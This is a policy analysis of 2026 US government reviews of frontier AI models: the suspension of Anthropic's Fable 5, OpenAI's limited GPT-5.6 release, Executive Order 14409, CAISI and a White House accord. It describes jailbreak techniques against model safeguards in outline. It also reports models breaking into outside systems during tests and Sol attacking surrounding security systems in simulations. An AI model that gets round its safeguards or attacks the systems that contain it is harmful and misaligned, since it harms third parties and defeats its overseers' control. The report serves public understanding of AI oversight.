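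Much less is public about the American tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions "thousands of hours" of red teaming in the weeks before launch, but that total combines the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff. The statement doesn't name the US agency or give its share of the hours. The system card has no section on CAISI, but it describes an unnamed outside partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final safeguards and got no harmful answers to single requests. The partner could have been CAISI, which used public jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but it could equally have been someone else.

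Private testers had found some weaknesses in the safeguards. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. Contestants attacked a substitute model, Opus 4.8, protected by similar filters, and couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, got the same substitute model to exploit a Firefox flaw, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore knew at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible, and considered them an acceptable risk as long as universal ones remained slow and expensive to develop.

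### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, gives the terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, until further notice. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models late that evening (Kahn 2026).

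The order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Americans lost access too because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

Business customers made the problem harder. A law firm's alert in National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, pointed out that companies had built Claude into their own tools and automated systems. A request could therefore come from a customer's software on behalf of an employee Anthropic knew nothing about. The department had ordered a restriction by nationality, but in practice it led to a recall, and it isn't clear whether officials intended that.

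### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

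Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow holes like this one, so a government that recalled models on such evidence would stop almost all new releases.

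The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone could use it on harder software, where the model behind Fable 5 has a large advantage over its competitors. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but the tests it describes only repeat the report's examples.

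Anthropic also complained about how the government had presented its evidence. The letter contained no specifics, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. By that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to guess which finding it was supposed to answer.

The government said much less in public. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cited a senior official who said Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, which implies that the two sides had discussed the problem before the order. Anthropic's statement doesn't describe such a discussion.

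There is a better case for the order than the one officials made publicly. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the general public. AISI had made progress against them within days, and Amazon's researchers had got past them in another way. Officials might not have known immediately whether the new jailbreak was narrow or broad. If it was broad, foreign intelligence services could have used it over the weekend to build exploits that nobody could take back. On this reasoning, it was sensible to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

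This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than an 18-day one. It also doesn't explain why the government couldn't put its evidence in writing, although some of that evidence may have been classified.

### What Anthropic did to get the model back

Anthropic held virtual meetings with officials after the shutdown, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. An export control restricts who gets access, and a short list of American organisations is much easier to check than Fable 5's users around the world. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

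The main technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic trained in close collaboration with the government to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. By the company's own account, the blocked behaviour was not dangerous, and the new filter interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

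Anthropic also made commitments about future models. It promised government evaluators expanded early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators. It promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the resulting fixes for independent testing. It also promised to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this work. It did not promise a minimum testing period or say that it would hold back a release if the testers objected.

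Two parts of the Commerce Department checked the result. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, assessed "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing that assessment when he withdrew the controls.

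CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic's account, and the 99% figure also comes from the company. If that account is accurate, the verdict supports Anthropic's side of the argument, because it also covers the original safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past. The department's technical experts would then have praised the safeguards on a model that the department had suspended.

It's hard to tell how much the new filter and the security commitments each contributed to the decision. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments. MeriTalk gave a similar account that also mentioned the new safeguards. Lutnick described a much broader goal than fixing one jailbreak. According to Bove (2026), he said the government had spent two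 weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### Export law as a safety tool

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. These count as exports because the foreigner could take the knowledge home. Lutnick's letter cited provisions on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. According to the National Law Review alert, this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

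The order was far broader than this legal basis suggests. The cited provisions concern the armed forces of adversaries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. On its face, the order required a licence for AISI's British testers, who were still testing the safeguards for weaknesses when the model launched.

The order was also too narrow to deal with a jailbreak. It did not stop American criminals from using Fable 5, with or without Amazon's technique. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it could have complied fully while more than 300 million people could still exploit the flaw.

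It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Customers receive Fable 5's answers but never get a copy of the model. In its alert, the law firm assumed that access through a programming interface could count as an export, and warned companies to check whether foreign employees were using the model indirectly. That is a cautious reading for clients who want to avoid penalties. A court might not agree that providing a model's answers counts as exporting the model.

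Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that a statute should set out a transparent, fair process for doing so, based on technical facts. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, leaving these legal questions unresolved.

### What remains voluntary

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, participation was to be voluntary. The directive didn't strictly contradict this, since Anthropic could have refused the tests, and it did release Fable 5 while AISI was still working. But only the testing was voluntary, and taking part gave the company no protection once officials decided that the model was dangerous.

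The June 30 commitments are harder to call voluntary. No law required them, but Anthropic negotiated them while the government was keeping the company's most capable models off the market, and soon after it had filed for a stock market listing. Anthropic could have refused, but doing so might have been very expensive.

The episode also changes the risks of being frank with CAISI. A developer that tells CAISI about an unfixed flaw is telling the department that can suspend its product. No public evidence shows that CAISI's tests led to the directive, and Anthropic traces it to Amazon's report. Still, a developer's lawyers may now want to control what its engineers write down. But the same risk could persuade a company to involve the government earlier, so that officials don't first hear about a flaw from someone else. Anthropic took this approach, and two weeks after the directive OpenAI gave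 GPT-5.6 a limited release at the government's request.

### Whether longer testing would have prevented the suspension

A longer test would probably have been useful. AISI was already working on changes that might have extended its jailbreak to complete attacks, and a universal jailbreak would have been far more serious than anything in Amazon's report. With a few more weeks, AISI might have found one and Anthropic could have fixed it before launch. (By June 30, according to Anthropic, nobody had found one.)

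More time is less likely to have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had asked several of its outside testers to get the model to do clearly offensive work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or writing ransomware. Amazon's technique produced something closer to a defensive code review, which those testers had less reason to look for. If they had found the technique, Anthropic would probably have classified it as minor and launched anyway, as it did with the two jailbreaks from the competition.

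Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and further attacks on the filters wouldn't have settled the disagreement. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and in July published an early version that rates jailbreaks partly by how much they add to the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of other factors. Anthropic took this position in June, so the government may not accept it. But if the two sides had agreed on any such scale before June 9, they could at least have argued about Amazon's report before the department sent its letter.

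## GPT-5.6: a limited release at the government's request

While Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper mid-range model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The White House asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small group of customers approved by the government. OpenAI reluctantly agreed, and it released them to the public on July 9, 2026, 13 days after the first customers got access. No official had ordered the company to wait, and it could legally have launched without doing so.

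### What officials asked for, and why

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and a second part of the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. It isn't public how much of this was hands-on testing and how much was OpenAI presenting its own results.

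On June 24, Altman discussed the model on a call with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, gives a sterner account, in which OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release and Lutnick warned it not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

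The source told Axios that the administration made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that such a model had adequate safeguards. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, adds that officials worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services using such models to find software flaws.

The comparison with Mythos was reasonable, at least for Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claims that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-writing while producing about a third as much text. AISI found that Sol took over a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 had succeeded in six of ten attempts at a similar test. But Irregular, a private security lab, rated Sol's hacking ability as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better,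 and OpenAI placed the model below "Critical", the top level of its risk scale.

The comparison doesn't fit Luna, which did worse on OpenAI's own hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. OpenAI still says it limited all three models at the government's request. Officials may have wanted to check the safeguards, which the models largely share, before any version was released, but nobody has publicly given that explanation.

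### Twenty customers

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, which used the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, mentions Amazon's Bedrock cloud service as another route. OpenAI didn't identify the customers or say what kinds of organisation they came from.

OpenAI described the government's role differently in public and to its staff. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a memo to staff the day before, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but that they couldn't share details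 of how the White House decided. These accounts are compatible, because feedback amounts to approval if OpenAI removes every name that officials object to. None of the reports mentions a customer that officials turned down.

OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad. Late on July 7, it announced a general release for July 9. It immediately began expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9*.

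News reports described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right about the law, because President Trump's June 2 executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. But Lutnick had reportedly asked for approval from across the government, and OpenAI waited until it believed it had that approval.

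### What changed before general release

CAISI did additional testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Neither has published what CAISI tested or found.

On the day of the general release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to Quartz, he described a process in which federal reviewers flagged concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Smillie (2026) pointed out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman didn't say what the changes were.

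OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models dated June 26. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9 and includes several things missing from the preview version.

The best-documented changes are repairs to the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from June 3 and tested for more than a month, so their work must have continued into the preview. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. AISI also attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements in response. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI still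 expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI doesn't date these repairs, so some may have come before June 26. In one of them, OpenAI's automated attacker had found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and the company reduced that rate to zero. Both figures appear in the June report, so this repair came before June 26, and neither the preview nor CAISI's extra testing can have caused it.

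In July OpenAI also described a "more conservative approach" to cybersecurity, in which Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model. The stricter blocking may be one of Altman's changes, but OpenAI compared Sol with earlier models, so the figure doesn't show that it tightened the filters during the preview. On OpenAI's own test set, the monitoring system caught 81.6% of dangerous cyber material in the June report and 80.6% in July. The extra blocking therefore probably falls mostly on borderline requests, including some from legitimate security researchers, although OpenAI had said the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks.

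OpenAI also added rules for customers who get access to stronger hacking capabilities because their work is defensive. Individual members of this programme must now turn on extra account security, and OpenAI was taking steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions". This is the closest match to officials' known concerns. But the June report referred readers to an earlier announcement for details, so some of these rules may be older than the preview.

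The models themselves probably stayed the same. All three models' scores for refusing dangerous biology requests are identical to three decimal places in both reports, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had retrained them and repeated the test.

OpenAI changed its product in the weeks before general release and has documented some of what it did. But only Altman's word supports the claim that US officials prompted "many" changes. The July report has sections on AISI's work but none on CAISI's, and OpenAI doesn't attribute any particular fix to an American agency. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", and CAISI had found a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier, so his claim is plausible. But he also had a good reason to flatter officials who would review his next model.

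### Objections to the process

OpenAI objected publicly on the day the preview began. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had accepted the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. The executive order had called for such a process, but officials hadn't yet built it.

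If Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, as OpenAI believes, each week of delay left open flaws that defenders could have repaired. But the benefit of an earlier release depends on safeguards that stop attackers from using the same model, and AISI was getting past those safeguards within hours. The 13-day delay was worthwhile, provided that OpenAI used it to repair them.

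Outside critics were more concerned about the government's discretion. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built on existing legal powers. That description fits the export controls on Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI, which used no legal power. The request is harder to challenge as a result, because a company that follows it has no formal decision to appeal. A customer left off the list might not find out that officials had objected.

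Without published criteria, it is also hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on June 26, the day OpenAI was limited to about 20 customers, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. By that measure, the government treated Anthropic more favorably, even though its model had fewer safeguards. But Anthropic had been forced to withdraw two products already in use, while OpenAI only had to delay one.

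Officials suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow and harmless. They raised no public objection to the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more. The difference may be justified. AISI had inside information that a real attacker would lack, OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks before launch, and US officials may have had classified evidence about Fable 5. Politics may also have played a role. The Decoder suggests that a likely factor was Anthropic's tense relationship with the Pentagon after the company refused to allow uses in domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Published criteria would at least let outsiders check whether officials had applied the same test to both companies.

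### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI would probably have cooperated to some extent even if the government had never acted against Anthropic. In May, Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* that the company had already given the government early access to that model. OpenAI's talks about GPT-5.6 began before the June 12 directive, and it had expected that it might need to stagger the release. In its announcement, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

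According to Axios, OpenAI had not expected that the government would have to approve each customer or that the launch would start with only about 20. Technical findings are unlikely to explain why OpenAI accepted those terms. CAISI's additional testing came after the request, and nobody has described a flaw that the government found before June 26 and OpenAI had missed. OpenAI thought the model was safe enough for wide release within weeks. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, which is a reason to satisfy officials whether or not they are right about the danger.

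The action against Anthropic had made refusal much riskier. The secretary who called Altman had just shown he could take a competitor's best models off the market in an evening. The Information also reported that officials had raised no objections when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. If so, OpenAI had a strong reason to wait for explicit approval rather than treat silence as consent.

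Officials therefore most likely made the request because of their view of Sol's capabilities, and OpenAI most likely accepted its strictest terms mainly because it feared a similar order. The repairs to the safeguards came instead from testing, much of it by AISI and private firms. OpenAI would probably have made many of them anyway, but the delay gave it more time to do so before the public could use the models.

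Altman said on July 9 that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly. In September, when OpenAI was close to releasing its next major model, Astra, he called the model's voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). By then Anthropic's models had been back on the market for two months, so OpenAI was still cooperating after the immediate crisis had ended. The Commerce Department still had the power it had used in June.

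## The US framework under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a procedure for reviewing frontier models. The United States still had no settled procedure when officials suspended Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The White House says the agencies finished on time, but it kept the procedure private, so the order remains the best public guide to how it works.

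### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in full by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with frontier models' cyber capabilities only. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was weak at hacking, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Clause (a) requires the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so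 a developer has no guarantee of learning how its own model did.

The clause then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult others in the Department of War, as well as the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. That is probably right in practice, because the order names nobody else to do it. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three departments must consult its parent, NIST, about section 3 as a whole, but NIST isn't among the offices the director must consult.

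Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

News reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have often described the access period as the 30 days before public release. Under the order, the period ends at the release to partners, which normally comes earlier. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would still be within the order's terms. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with their access. It protects the developer's secrets and intellectual property, but it doesn't require the government to report flaws or the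 developer to fix them.

The order is more specific about the partners' purpose, which is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A water utility that gets a powerful model a few weeks before criminals do can use it to find and fix its own flaws first. Section 2 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

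Clause (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. It does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under those laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no claim under the order.

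### One model through the timetable

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model to partners on March 18, 2027, and to the public on April 1. On February 2 it asks whether the model is covered. The NSA runs its classified tests and answers on February 16. If the answer is no, the developer can carry on as it would have without the order.

If the answer is yes and the developer opens access the same day, the government has the full 30 days before March 18. During that month the two sides also agree on a list of partners. If the testers report a serious flaw on March 10, the developer has eight days to fix it before the partners get the model and 22 days before the public does. The partners then have two weeks to use the model on their own systems. (The order sets no length for this stage, so it could just as well last two days.)

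The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's answer. If the NSA took four weeks to answer, until March 2, only 16 days would remain before the partner release. The developer could either give the government just those 16 days for testing or delay both releases by two weeks and lose sales.

A May draft of the order set a 90-day period. If that period had also ended at the partner release, the government would have had this model from February 16 to May 17, and the public would have waited until the end of May. The testers would have had plenty of time to attack the repaired safeguards again, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. But two extra months is a long time to keep a frontier model off the market, and because participation is voluntary, developers are more likely to refuse a longer period.

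### The framework finished in August

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but wouldn't describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could read the document but not scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that they were working essentially from memory.

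The contents are therefore known from people who attended, mostly through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, one of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The NSA's classified threshold may be more exact, but a developer needs to know roughly where it stands before asking.

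The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download and run. Advice before release would matter most for these models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. But the most capable models are closed, and a voluntary American framework would have little influence over the Chinese developers who publish many of the strongest open ones.

Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. These rules address a worry for developers, who would be handing their most valuable product to people they don't employ.

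Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This leaves less time to fix problems, and it fits poorly with the order, which lets developers ask about models still under development.

Late submission creates a second problem, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its models, and in early August Meta became the third major developer to report one, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Reviewers who first see a model a month before its release can't prevent accidents during the developer's earlier tests. The framework could at least have required developers to report such accidents publicly, as some people were demanding by September,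 but the final version had no process for this. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it mostly put existing practice in writing. Five weeks after the meeting, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House still hadn't published the framework. Axios's sources still didn't know how companies were supposed to engage the government or who would review the models.

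### GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave the model a goal, source code and tools, but no ideas about how to attack. In 29 hours, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on a version that lacked some of its protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The NSA's threshold is secret, but one that excluded Astra would be hard to justify.

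Little is publicly known about what US agencies did with the model. Altman praised the voluntary review, and OpenAI's leaders said the company had worked closely with government partners so that those partners knew about Astra's hacking skills and could get access to them. In these remarks, they didn't say which agency tested the model, how long it had or what it found.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributes the model's delay to its own safety framework and its own accident, the Hugging Face break-in, and doesn't mention government testing. It paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. Its framework requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and it held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested those safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation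 based on the break-in, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

The GPT-6 Astra launch resembled the sequence in the order. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. But those organisations came from Daybreak, OpenAI's own programme for cyber defenders, and *Path to Astra* doesn't mention officials choosing any of them.

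The dates also make it doubtful that Astra went through the full new procedure. Thirty days of government access before September 3 would have had to begin on August 4, the day officials briefed companies on the finished framework. Any testing in August more likely took place under older arrangements, such as OpenAI's agreement with CAISI.

OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and attributed the decision to its own tests. OpenAI and the government publish so little about government reviews that outsiders can't tell whether a government finding also contributed.

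### CAISI since June

The order gave the central decision to the NSA when CAISI was in a weak position to compete for it. The administration hired a new director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports these leadership changes and the departure of other staff.

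CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they implemented the June order. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August, and it was still in force in November. The White House had declared the framework complete three months earlier, but officials said in September that they were still working with companies on implementation.

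Because of the halt, outsiders learn of CAISI's recent findings mainly from the companies it tests, which have little reason to announce unfavourable ones. Its favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, for example, became known through the developer.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. One measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, or 4% of CAISI's annual budget, for part of the testing of one model. Even with help from other agencies and from developers, CAISI can't match the volume of a developer's own testing. Its best-documented success, the attack on ChatGPT Agent, depended on expertise rather than volume.

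Pre-release testing is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

The agency's new name, CAISSI, stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name matches a September 29 presidential order directing the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

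In a potentially bigger change, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

### The White House Accord

On the day he changed the terminology, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

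Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

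The accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies throughout a model's development. A company that kept its promises would be watching for something like the Hugging Face break-in months before any government review began. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can choose its own auditor, and the Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The administration hasn't said how it will check that companies comply.

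The accord also leaves CAISI's role uncertain. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were also setting up internal evaluation and hiring outsiders. One answer is that private auditors lack classified information, such as how foreign intelligence services attack computers. Private firms already do much of the same testing for ordinary jailbreaks.

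The signatories accepted that their commitments could later become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Politicians and companies had been discussing legislation since at least June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions a bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which appeared in the same week as the order. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

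### Criticisms and replies

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer may lose up to a month. Hospitals and utilities may lose their head start if the NSA wrongly excludes a model. In both cases, the developer may never see the evidence, and nobody outside the government can check it.

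The NSA's defenders can reply that few organisations know as much about hacking, and that the agency knows about threats it can't describe in public. A single decision-maker is also faster than a committee, which matters when the review may last 30 days. These are good reasons to have the NSA design and run the tests, but weaker reasons to let it do so without anyone checking its work.

The federation proposes adding an assessor between the developer and the agencies. For this role, it suggests federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure facilities and staff who understand hacking, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud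 services for government use. The federation concedes that this would take more time and money.

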